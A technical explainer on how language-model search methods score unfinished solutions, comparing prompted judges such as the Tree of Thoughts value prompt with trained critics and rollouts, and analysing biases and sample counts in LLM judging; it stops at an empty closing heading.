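# Scoring partial solutions with a language model: a prompted judge or a trained value function

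## What it means to score an unfinished solution

Large language models solve mathematics problems, logic puzzles and games by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A model ordinarily writes a single sequence of steps, so one bad early step can spoil the rest. Search methods let the model write several alternative steps at each point and continue only from the better ones, which requires a score for every unfinished solution. Developers mainly get these scores by prompting a language model to judge how promising an unfinished solution looks, or by training a model on earlier attempts that ended in right and wrong answers. Which method works better depends partly on what the score should measure, and papers use the same few terms for different quantities.

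### The Game of 24

The Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, makes the quantities easy to see. The player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test language models, and one of its examples starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so a game takes three steps. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and from there 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 finish the game. The step 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which no sequence of operations can turn into 24. Both steps are correct arithmetic, but the second makes the game impossible to win.

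A *state*, or partial solution, is a problem together with the solution steps written so far. The *policy* is the language model that writes the next steps. States and steps form a *search tree*, with the bare problem at the root, a branch for every possible step, and a finished solution at the end of each path. When the problem is to make 24 from four numbers, the tree is small. There are six pairs to choose from and at most six results per pair, so there are at most 36 first steps. Each state then allows at most 18 second steps, and each state after that at most six third steps, which gives at most 3,888 finished games. A computer can list them instantly and determine exactly which states can still make 24. Nobody can list every path for a written proof or a word problem, because the next step may be any sentence.

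### Value, reachability and step correctness

The *value* of a state is the probability that a given policy, continuing from that state, reaches a correct final answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and there it means the expected sum of future rewards. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, spell out why the two definitions agree. If a correct final answer earns 1, everything else earns 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then

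V(s) = 1 × P(correct answer from s) + 0 × P(wrong answer from s) = P(correct answer from s).

The value of a partial solution depends on the policy that completes it. Suppose a player picks two numbers at random and then one of the six possible results at random. From 4, 4, 10, this player wins only by pairing the 10 with one of the 4s (probability 2/3), subtracting 4 from 10 (1/6), and multiplying the remaining two numbers (1/6). The value is therefore 1/54, or about 0.02. For a competent player, the value of the same three numbers is close to 1.

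*Reachability* means that at least one continuation leads to a correct answer, regardless of who writes it. The state 4, 4, 10 is reachable in this sense, but 10, 13, 13 is not. A value above zero implies reachability, but a reachable state can have a very low value. The games that Yao and colleagues used all have solutions, yet GPT-4, writing its steps in one pass, solved 4% of them in 2023. The average value of their starting states for GPT-4 used this way was therefore about 0.04.

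Outside games with fixed moves, reachability needs a further rule to be informative. A writer of free text can always cross out a mistake and start again, so a correct solution is reachable from almost every state if any text may follow. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) therefore count a solution as successful only if its intermediate steps are also valid. They define the "value function" of a state as whether any continuation succeeds, which this report calls reachability.

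*Step correctness* measures only whether the steps written so far are free of error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. The paper applies this label to the whole partial solution, so every step after the first error also counts as wrong. By this standard, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct.

A partial solution that contains an error can still have a high chance of success, because a capable policy may repair the error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to 100 grade-school word problems, once intact and once with a false result in one equation. One damaged opening stated that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given another that stated "40 − 7 = 89", Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo, recomputed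 it as 33 and finished correctly. Across all the problems, Ministral 3B, a small model, fell from 80% correct on the intact openings to 22% on the damaged ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% and 99%. A perfect error detector would fail every damaged opening, so it would wrongly predict Sonnet's result on nearly all of them.

| State | Steps correct? | Answer reachable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
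| 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10 | yes | yes | 0.02 for a random player, near 1 for a good one |
| 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13, 13 | yes | no | 0 for everyone |
| Word problem with a false sum | no | yes, if the writer may redo the sum | on average 0.22 for Ministral 3B, 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Training the model also changes the value of a partial solution. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) measured value directly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 131 competition-style problems, sampling 32 continuations from each state. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from the bare problem, 38.3% after the first 30% of one of its own failed solutions, and 70.3% after the first 30% of a successful one. A failed solution may have no error in its first 30%, so these figures measure value,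 not step correctness. Kim and colleagues then trained the model to continue from failed beginnings, and the drop in accuracy from starting with one shrank from 12 points to 6.5. Each version of the model continued from its own failures, so the states differed somewhat, but a smaller drop is what one would expect if the model had learned to recover.

The field's vocabulary hides these differences. A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a solution, but researchers use the term for scores with different meanings. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use it for step correctness and note that others use it for something close to value. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says a PRM estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", which are separate properties, as the 4 + 9 example shows. *Learning to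 Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) went further and labelled a step correct whenever enough sampled continuations from it ended in the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object to this substitution because a policy can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. Anyone comparing two scorers should therefore first find out which quantity each one estimates.

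### Where the number comes from

A *prompted estimator* is a language model that is prompted to score states without being trained to do so. It may be the policy itself or a different model. The prompt contains the state and a request for a rating, such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", which a program converts into a number. This requires no labelled data, and a developer can have it running in an afternoon. However, each score requires at least one model call, and the prompt's wording determines what the model estimates, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend. For example, the question of whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24 is about reachability and doesn't specify which policy will continue from that state.

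A *trained critic* is a model whose weights developers have fitted to predict the value of states. They usually train it on *outcome labels*, which record only whether a finished solution's final answer was right. Yu and colleagues sample many solutions to each training problem, check the answers, and give every partial solution the same label as the finished solution it came from. Nobody has to read the individual steps, but the method requires problems with known answers, computing power for sampling and fitting, and access to a model whose weights can be changed. The critic estimates value for the policy that generated the training solutions.

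*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction between dedicated evaluators and a policy that scores its own work. According to the survey, self-scoring relies less on outside data and doesn't require maintaining a second model.

Critics and prompts both need something to check them against, and that is usually a *rollout*: one continuation of a state to a final answer by the policy. The share of correct rollouts estimates the value. With n rollouts and outcomes R₁ to Rₙ, each 1 or 0,

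V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n.

Rollouts measure value as defined, but they require a way to check the final answer. A program can check an answer in the game of 24 but not the answer to a new examination question with no answer key, so developers mostly run rollouts on training problems and use the results to label states for a critic. This takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from each step. That comes to at least 24 million rollouts for the first steps alone.

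A smaller model can write the rollouts with less compute, but they then estimate a different value. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) used rollouts from a small model, fine-tuned on the same data as the main model to keep the two similar. On two hard benchmarks, where the small model performed much worse, it used rollouts from the main model instead.

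### How far to trust a handful of rollouts

Each rollout behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "correct" with probability v. The average of n independent tosses has a standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, of

√(v(1 − v) / n).

The standard error is largest at v = 0.5, where it is 0.18 with eight rollouts, 0.125 with sixteen and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) states that, for any v, the estimate from n rollouts lies within √(ln(2/η) / 2n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − η. For 95% confidence, this bound is 0.48 with eight rollouts, which is too wide to be of much use, and 0.14 with a hundred.

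Search compares states, so each comparison is affected by the noise in two estimates. If one state has value 0.5, its sibling has value 0.7, and each value is estimated from eight rollouts, the worse state's estimate will equal or exceed the better one's 28% of the time.

Rollouts also have trouble distinguishing a low value from zero. From 4, 4, 10 the random player fails eight times in a row with probability (53/54)⁸, or 86%, which leaves the same record as the dead state 10, 13, 13. Even a hundred rollouts all fail 15% of the time. This affects labels, which are commonly made from rollouts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried "soft" labels, the share of eight rollouts that succeed, which estimates value, and "hard" labels, which count a step as correct if any of the eight succeeds. Hard labels come close to reachability, but only for states from which the policy succeeds fairly often. At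 a value of 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time and the step is labeled "incorrect".

A critic trained on the share of rollouts that succeed also learns the noise in that share. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that K successes in N rollouts is one draw from a binomial distribution, and that repeating the rollouts from the same state could give a different K. Their critic outputs a range of plausible values instead of a single number, and is trained to make the observed count likely. With 16 rollouts per state in the training data, it beat a standard critic at choosing among 16 finished solutions by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps.

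### What the scores are for

*Breadth-first search* extends every state at one level of the tree before it moves to the next. In the Game of 24, this means up to 36 states, then 648, then 3,888. *Beam search* keeps only the b best-scoring states at each level. With b = 5, the counts drop to 36, 90 and 30. But if the state 4, 4, 10 isn't among the top five, beam search never returns to it.

*Depth-first search* follows the most promising branch to its end and backs up when the branch fails. It can also use *pruning*, which means backing up early when a state's score falls below a threshold and abandoning everything beneath that state. A score that is too low can therefore make the search miss the solution, whereas one that is too high only wastes some steps.

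*Monte Carlo tree search* spreads its effort according to accumulated results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, trace it to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go and describe a cycle of four phases. The procedure walks down the tree to a state at its edge, adds new steps there, estimates how good the result is by a rollout, and passes that estimate back up to every state on the path. On the way down it picks the step with the highest

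Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average result of that step so far, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the state above it, and c a constant that sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose c = 1 and N = 12. A step with average 0.6 after ten tries gets 1.10, and a step with average 0.5 after two tries gets 1.61, so the search tries the less familiar step next. A critic or a prompted estimator can take the place of the rollout, as the critic does in AlphaZero, the game-playing program from DeepMind. Repeated visits can correct a misleading early score here, which a beam cannot do.

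In *best-of-N*, the policy writes N complete solutions without building a tree, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. A solution's score is often the last, lowest or average of its step scores.

The remaining use is in training the policy itself, where the change in value across a step indicates how much credit the step deserves. For the random player, the step 10 − 4 = 6 raises the value from 1/54 to 1/6. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method, trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate these values, and *TPPO* (2026), a recent variant, includes a check of the critic against rollouts from the same states. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, describe the drawback that the critic has to keep training because the policy keeps changing. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic and compares each attempt with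 the average of a group of attempts at the same problem, so the computation goes into sampling instead. *$V_0$* proposes a model that takes a record of the policy's past successes and failures and predicts its chance on a new problem without retraining, though only from the bare problem and not from a partial solution. In search after training, if a developer replaces the policy with a better one, the critic still estimates the old policy's chances, whereas a prompted estimator needs no refitting because it was never fitted to a policy.

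## Writing a prompt that scores states

A developer writing a scoring prompt chooses what to ask the model, what to show it besides the state, and how to convert its reply into a number. These choices determine whether the score comes closest to measuring value, reachability or step correctness.

### What to ask and what to show

The question "Can this still be finished?" checks whether a solution is still reachable from the current state. "Is this step right?" checks only the step itself, so a model that always answered it correctly would still approve 4 + 9 = 13, even though the target can't be reached after it. "Which of these candidates is best?" ranks the states only relative to each other. A model can pick the best of five states when none of them can lead to a solution, so a search can't use the answer to decide when to abandon a branch.

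None of these questions mentions a policy. For the score to be closer to a value, the prompt has to specify which policy will finish the solution, for instance by asking how often the model itself would reach the right answer from the current state. Whether a model can estimate its own success rate accurately has to be tested.

Most scoring prompts are *few-shot*, meaning they contain a few worked examples. The examples set the format of the reply and show the model where one verdict ends and the next begins. They can also show trial continuations, in which the model tries a few next steps before giving a verdict. This resembles a rollout, except that the model stops early and checks its own result.

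### The Tree of Thoughts value prompt

The best-known scoring prompt is Yao and colleagues' prompt for the Game of 24. Its full text is in the code released with their paper, *tree of thought llm* (2023). It opens with the instruction "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24" and a choice of "sure", "likely" or "impossible". (The paper uses "maybe" instead of "likely".) Eight worked examples follow, and then the numbers to judge. The last column below comes from trying every combination and isn't in the prompt.

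| Numbers | Trials in the example | Verdict in the example | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | 10 + 14 = 24 | sure | yes |
| 11, 12 | four operations, all failing | impossible | no |
| 4, 4, 10 | two failures, then (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure | yes |
| 4, 9, 11 | 9 + 11 + 4 = 24 | sure | yes |
| 5, 7, 8 | 20 and 21 | likely | no |
| 5, 6, 6 | 17 and 6 | likely | yes, 5 × 6 − 6 |
| 10, 10, 11 | 31 and 10, "too big" | impossible | no |
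| 1, 3, 3 | 9 and 12, "too small" | impossible | no |

With two numbers left, the model can try every operation, so its verdict is close to a proof. Three numbers allow up to 108 ways to finish, but the examples stop after one to three attempts. If these fail, the verdict depends on whether the numbers look about the right size. Rejecting a state because its numbers are too small can be sound, since no combination of 1, 3 and 3 exceeds 12. Rejecting one because its numbers are too big is only a rule of thumb, because subtraction and division can shrink them. For instance, 10, 12 and 12 are larger than the example's 10, 10 and 11, yet 12 × (12 − 10) = 24. A model that imitates that example may therefore reject a state that can still reach 24.

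The examples label two states "likely", one winnable and one not. The winnable one is 5, 6 and 6, which the sample game in the code's documentation passes through before winning. "Likely" is a reasonable label once the model has stopped searching, but the examples also teach it to stop early.

The program sends the model only the remaining numbers, not the steps that produced them. If the policy wrote 13 − 9 = 5, the model would judge 4, 5 and 10 and couldn't notice the mistake. The model therefore estimates whether the target can be reached from the numbers as written, not whether the earlier steps were correct. A separate prompt has it judge finished answers and includes examples of answers that use an extra number, leave numbers out or get the arithmetic wrong.

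For each state, the program requests three replies at a temperature of 0.7, so that the replies can differ. It reads the last line of each, converts "impossible" to 0.001, "likely" to 1 and "sure" to 20, and adds the three numbers. A comment in the code calls this conversion ad hoc. The score ranks states by their number of "sure" replies and breaks ties by their number of "likely" replies. For example, one "sure" and two "impossible" replies give 20.002, while three "likely" replies give 3.

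Beam search uses only the ranking, so any number from 3 upwards for "sure" would give the same result as 20. Monte Carlo tree search also uses the size of the scores. The exploration term in its formula is usually around 1 and would have little effect next to scores of up to 60, so a developer should first rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

When converting replies to scores, the program recognises a verdict only if the last line is exactly the lower-case word. A reply that ends in "Sure" or "sure." adds nothing to the score, which is less than "impossible" adds. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that rebuilds the method, converts replies to lower case first. In its trial runs, GPT-4 answered "sure" three times for 3 and 8, for a score of 60, and "impossible" three times for 2 and 7, for a score of 0.003. Two-number states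 like these are easy and don't test the model's judgement of size. Code adapted from the program should count unreadable replies separately, because otherwise a formatting problem looks like low ratings from the model.

### What the prompt achieved

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested the value prompt on 100 games from the harder end of a list of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games in one pass. With the value prompt and a beam search, it solved 45% when the search kept one state per level and 74% when it kept five. The gain from keeping five states suggests that the scores often ranked a winnable state near the top but not first.

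A later run with the released code scored 69%. Yao attributes the change to randomness in GPT-4's replies, so a gap of a few points on 100 games is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

The 74% is a joint result of the proposed steps, the scores and the beam. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 19% when it did both jobs. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues also split the jobs between the two models:

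| Model proposing steps | Model scoring states | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Performance fell by 10 points when the weaker model replaced the scorer and by 43 when it replaced the proposer. Part of the reason must be that even a good scorer can't help if the proposer never suggests a winning step. For this game, at least, a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to spend it on the proposer.

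A weak proposer with a strong scorer can exceed 31%, though. In *Plan of Thoughts*, Liu (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct propose the steps and GPT-4-Turbo give the same three verdicts. Liu reports a success rate of 89.4% on 100 games, although a single run of 100 games can't produce a fraction of a percent. GPT-4-Turbo gave each verdict as a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at a time, without writing out any trials first. Liu treated each verdict as a noisy observation of a hidden quantity and used a form of Monte Carlo tree search that could go back to an earlier state or ask for a new step. The search had up to an hour per game. The models were also different versions from those Yao and colleagues used, so the gain can't be credited to the scores. More plausibly, a search that can revisit its decisions tolerates rough scores better than a beam search does.

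### Reading the probability of "yes"

Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program that samples a verdict throws this information away. It can instead put a yes-or-no question to the model and read the two probabilities directly:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.18 for one state, and 0.45 and 0.35 for another. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives scores of 0.78 and 0.56. A program that only takes the more likely word gets "yes" both times and can't rank the states. Reading the probabilities takes one call per state and gives a finely graded score. The same method works with a rating scale, where the score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities.

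*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, introduced Reasoning via Planning, a search method that uses such scores. The model answers whether a proposed reasoning step is correct, and the probability of "Yes" becomes part of the step's reward. The question is about the step's correctness, but the search uses the answer to decide where to go next. According to Wei and colleagues, one model writes the steps, predicts the state each one leads to and supplies the reward.

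The reward differs from task to task. For Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks into a required arrangement, Hao and colleagues combined two other signals: the log-probability that the model assigns to the action, and a score that grows with the number of goal conditions the new arrangement meets. The log-probability is easy to compute, but it measures how typical a step is for the model, and a common mistake can also be typical.

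In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how reliable such probabilities are. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability of "true". For their largest models, the scores were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, so about 70% of the answers scored around 0.7 were right. The models also judged an answer more accurately when the prompt included several of their own other attempts at the question. These results are for finished answers, and the calibration may not carry over to partial solutions, whose value depends on the policy that completes them.

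In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own success before it answers. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, marked them right or wrong, and trained an extra output of the model, called a *head*, to predict success from the question alone. This head is a trained critic that scores the problem before any solution steps are written. It partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but was less well calibrated on them.

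A program can read a model's answer probabilities only if the provider makes them available, and it has to add up variants such as "Yes" and "yes", which are separate tokens. Liu cautions that without fine-tuning the probabilities are meaningful only in models with billions of parameters. They are also less informative when the model writes trial continuations before its verdict. Once it has written (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, the word "sure" is nearly certain to follow, so the probability of that word no longer reflects how uncertain it was that the model would find that line.

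### One candidate at a time, in pairs or as a list

A prompt can present candidates one at a time (*pointwise* scoring), two at a time (*pairwise*) or all together (*listwise*). *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compares all three in the same system. Its policy, TMAX-9B, is a 9-billion-parameter model that carries out software tasks by typing terminal commands. At each step the policy proposes eight commands, and a prompted estimator picks one to run. The candidates are commands rather than steps of a written solution, but the selection problem is the same.

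In the pointwise form, the estimator scores each command from 0 to 10 in a separate call. The eight calls can run in parallel, but the scores have to be comparable across commands with quite different purposes. In the listwise form, the estimator receives all eight commands in one call and selects the best, but it has to compare them all at once.

In the pairwise form, the estimator scores two commands from 1 to 10 and names a winner. Comparing N candidates in every possible pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or 28 for eight candidates. Kang and colleagues saved a few by first comparing neighbours in a random ring and then comparing every command with the four leaders, which took 22 to 25 calls. Each comparison counts in proportion to its margin, with weight

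w = max(|s_A − s_B| / 9, 0.1),

and a command's final score is the weighted share of comparisons it won. A command that wins one comparison 8 to 5 and loses another 6 to 7 has weights of 3/9 and 1/9, so its score is 3/4.

The test covered 98 tasks with three runs each. Without any selection, TMAX-9B completed 50.0% of the runs. With TMAX-9B also acting as the estimator, Kang and colleagues found:

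| Form | Calls for eight candidates | Runs completed | Estimator's output per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 51.0% | 600 tokens |
| Pointwise | 8 | 52.4% | 7,000 tokens |
| Pairwise | 28 (22–25 used) | 54.8% | 125,700 tokens |

Pairwise scoring did best, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for its gain over no selection runs from −0.7 to +10.2 points, and the gaps between the three forms are smaller than that gain. Pairwise scoring also produced 18 times as much text as pointwise scoring.

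A stronger estimator made a much larger difference. The same policy completed 68.0% of the runs when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose from the list in a single call, 17 points more than with TMAX-9B in the same form. Kang and colleagues used only lists with GPT-5.6 Sol because of its cost, so the study can't show whether a strong model would also choose better in pairs. When TMAX-9B judged stored pairs, it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 59% of them, and the two models had the same favourite in only 39% of states. Training TMAX-9B on about 117,000 of the stronger model's comparisons raised its pairwise result to 57.1%, still well below 68.0%.

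In the Game of 24, by contrast, the choice of scorer mattered much less than the choice of proposer. One likely reason is that a model can try out sums in its reply, but has to predict what a command will do. Another OpenAI model classified the trained estimator's clear errors, and about two thirds were about what a command does or whether it could run.

The closest comparison for reasoning problems is an older paper, *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024). It replaced pointwise scores with pairwise comparisons inside the Tree of Thoughts search, using GPT-3.5. Pairwise comparison never did worse, but the improvements were small. Success rose from 34.3% to 36.3% on 100 games of 24, which came from an easier part of the list than the games Yao and colleagues used. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice arithmetic problems, it rose from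 57.1% to 59.0%. On Sudoku, it rose from 86.7% to 100% on 3×3 grids, stayed at 46.7% on 4×4 and rose from 46.7% to 50.0% on 5×5. Each size had ten puzzles and three runs, so the 5×5 gain is one extra success in thirty.

Letting rejected states compete again in later rounds often helped more than pairwise comparison. When Zhang, Han and colleagues made this change and kept the pointwise scores, the search solved 39.0% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 60.0% of the 4×4 Sudokus and 56.7% of the 5×5 ones. Pairwise comparison helped more only on AQuA. If a scorer is unreliable, it may be worth letting rejected states compete again before rewriting the prompt.

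Their full method also uses far fewer than 28 comparisons. It pairs the candidates at random, keeps the winners and repeats, so finding one winner among eight takes seven comparisons. But one wrong verdict against the best candidate eliminates it. If the best candidate wins each comparison with probability 0.8, it survives all three rounds only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. Readmitting the losers later gives it another chance.

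The search algorithm also restricts the choice. Pruning needs a score with a fixed meaning, which only the pointwise form provides. A beam that keeps five states needs a ranking, so a list prompt that returns one winner isn't enough. Tree of Thoughts used a list prompt for a creative-writing task, where the search needed to keep only one plan. GPT-4 was shown five plans and voted five times on which was the most promising.

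Pairwise comparison also works with probabilities. In another test, Kang and colleagues had the estimator answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning, and used the probability of each letter as the score. The share of runs completed rose from 54.8% to 56.1% with the 9-billion-parameter model, but fell from 41.5% to 38.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 71.8% with a 27-billion-parameter model. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The estimated cost of the whole system fell by 21% to 39%, so the one-letter answer is worth trying first.

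### Faults and how to detect them

**Most states get the same verdict.** If a scorer answers "likely" for almost every state, the choice between them depends on the program's tie-breaking rule, which may favour whichever step came first. Even a good scorer produces ties with the Tree of Thoughts conversion, because three replies allow only ten different totals and a game can have 36 first steps. A tally of the scores reveals the problem when nearly all of them fall in one or two bins. In the Game of 24, a computer can also list which states are winnable. If "likely" is as common among dead states as among winnable ones, the verdict doesn't help tell them apart.

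More precise instructions may spread the scores out. Kang and colleagues describe what each range of the 0-to-10 scale means, reserve 10 for a clearly decisive action, and cap the score at 2 for a command that declares the task finished without evidence. Using the probability the model assigns to its verdict also breaks ties.

**The order of the candidates changes the choice.** A developer can test for this by presenting every pair twice, in both orders. A consistent estimator picks the same candidate both times, so over 100 pairs the candidate shown first wins exactly 100 of the 200 comparisons. If it wins 130, the model must have picked the first position both times for at least 30 pairs. Kang and colleagues shuffle their lists and randomise which command appears first in most pairs. Shuffling prevents the bias from always helping the same candidate, but it doesn't improve the individual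 choices. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels much of the bias, but takes twice as many model calls.

**Small changes in wording can change the scores.** Zhang, Han and colleagues point out that a model may respond differently to two prompts with the same meaning, and their method varies the prompt when it repeats a comparison. To measure this, a developer can score the same fifty states with three paraphrases of the prompt and count how often the top choice changes. The test states shouldn't appear among the prompt's examples. For instance, the state 4, 4, 10 would be a poor test of the Tree of Thoughts prompt, because the prompt contains its solution.

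**Fluent text gets higher scores.** A long, confident explanation can make a bad step look good. One test is to rewrite a step in plainer or more elaborate language without changing its content, and check that the score stays the same. Another is to put a false number into a polished solution. If the prompt asks about step correctness, the score should drop.

The most direct remedy is to show the estimator less prose. The Tree of Thoughts prompt contains only the remaining numbers, so there is no style to reward. Kang and colleagues withhold the reasoning that the policy wrote before each command and instruct the estimator to judge the command itself, however confident any accompanying explanation sounds. But an estimator can't catch a mistake such as 13 − 9 = 5 in a step it isn't shown.

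## How many samples a prompted score needs

A developer who uses a prompted estimator chooses how many times the model scores the same state and how many labelled examples the prompt contains. Repeated scoring averages out the randomness in the model's replies. Labelled examples can change the reply the model tends to give.

### What averaging removes

The Tree of Thoughts program adds up three replies per state. How much steadier the total is than one reply depends on how far the replies share their mistakes. If scores and values both run from 0 to 1, the i-th score of a state s is

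xᵢ = V(s) + b + a(s) + eᵢ.

Here b is a bias that affects every state, such as a tendency to score too high. The term a(s) is an error specific to the state that recurs each time the model scores it. For instance, a model that has learned the "too big" rule of thumb will reject 10, 12 and 12 in most of its replies. Only eᵢ changes from one reply to the next. Let σ² be the combined variance of a(s) and eᵢ, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from a(s). Then ρ is also the correlation between the errors of two scorings of the same state.

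Each of k scores has error variance σ², and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of scores has covariance ρσ². The variance of their mean is therefore

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for yes-or-no votes, where σ² = p(1 − p). The square root gives the typical error, shown here for σ = 0.3:

| Scorings per state | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
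|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| no limit | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

At ρ = 0.5, the first two extra scorings reduce the error more than the next seventeen combined, and the error never falls below 0.21. Extra scorings improve rankings even less. If two states have values of 0.5 and 0.7 and the errors are roughly normal, one scoring of each puts the better state first 68% of the time, three scorings 72% and twenty 74%. Unlimited scorings would reach 75%.

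Averaging more samples reduces the variance of a score but not its bias b. A bias that is the same for every state doesn't change the ranking, but it can move scores across a pruning threshold. With b = −0.1, a state with value 0.35 scores 0.25 on average, so a search that prunes below 0.3 will usually discard it, even if it averages a thousand scores per state.

Measured correlations between repeated ratings of the same item are high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for models that check answers, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. With k ratings, the precision is the same as with k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is between 1.07 and 1.81 for the ten ratings here. The equivalent number of independent ratings can't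 exceed 1/ρ, however many ratings are taken. For one model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised it from 1.116 to 1.123.

Using several models makes the errors less correlated, but the models are still worth fewer independent judges than their number. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models compared pairs of answers. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth two independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If these correlations held for judges scoring states, averaging two scores from one family would leave 77% of a single score's variance, and averaging two from different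 families would leave 67%.

### Estimating the correlation and the bias

A pilot needs states whose values the developer already knows, usually from rollouts. A hundred states, each scored ten times, is a workable size. If the estimator replies in words, the developer first has to convert its verdicts to the same scale as the values, for instance by counting "sure" as 1, "likely" as 0.5 and "impossible" as 0.

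A state's mean score minus its true value, averaged over all states, estimates b. The variance of the ten scores within a state, averaged over all states, estimates (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the differences between mean score and true value across states estimates ρσ² plus a tenth of the within-state variance, because each mean still contains some noise.

Suppose the average difference is 0.08, the within-state variance is 0.045 and the variance of the differences is 0.0495. Then ρσ² = 0.0495 − 0.0045 = 0.045, so σ² = 0.09 and ρ = 0.5. The standard error of this average is about 0.02, so the estimator does score too high, and the developer can subtract 0.08 from every score. Noise in the rollouts increases the variance of the differences. With 100 rollouts per state, it adds at most 0.0025, which the developer can subtract from that variance.

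Without true values, a pilot shows only how well repeated scores agree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures this agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the scores that comes from differences between items rather than between repeats. Yagubyan treats that share as real differences in quality. But an error that recurs each time a particular item is scored would also count towards it, so an estimator can have a high intraclass correlation and still be badly wrong.

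A second model can expose part of the bias without known values. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02, which tied for first place, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99. They also split the variance of a benchmark score into parts due to the questions, the answers and the judges, plus a remainder. Adding questions or answers shrinks every part except the judges' part, which shrinks only with more judges.

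Their remedy is to assign judges to answers in strict rotation, so that differences in leniency cancel out in the benchmark average without extra scoring calls. Rotation would harm a search that scored each state once, because the state that drew the lenient judge would beat its siblings, so every sibling needs the same set of judges. Even then, a bias that all the judges share can be detected only by comparing their scores with true values.

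### What repeated scoring has achieved

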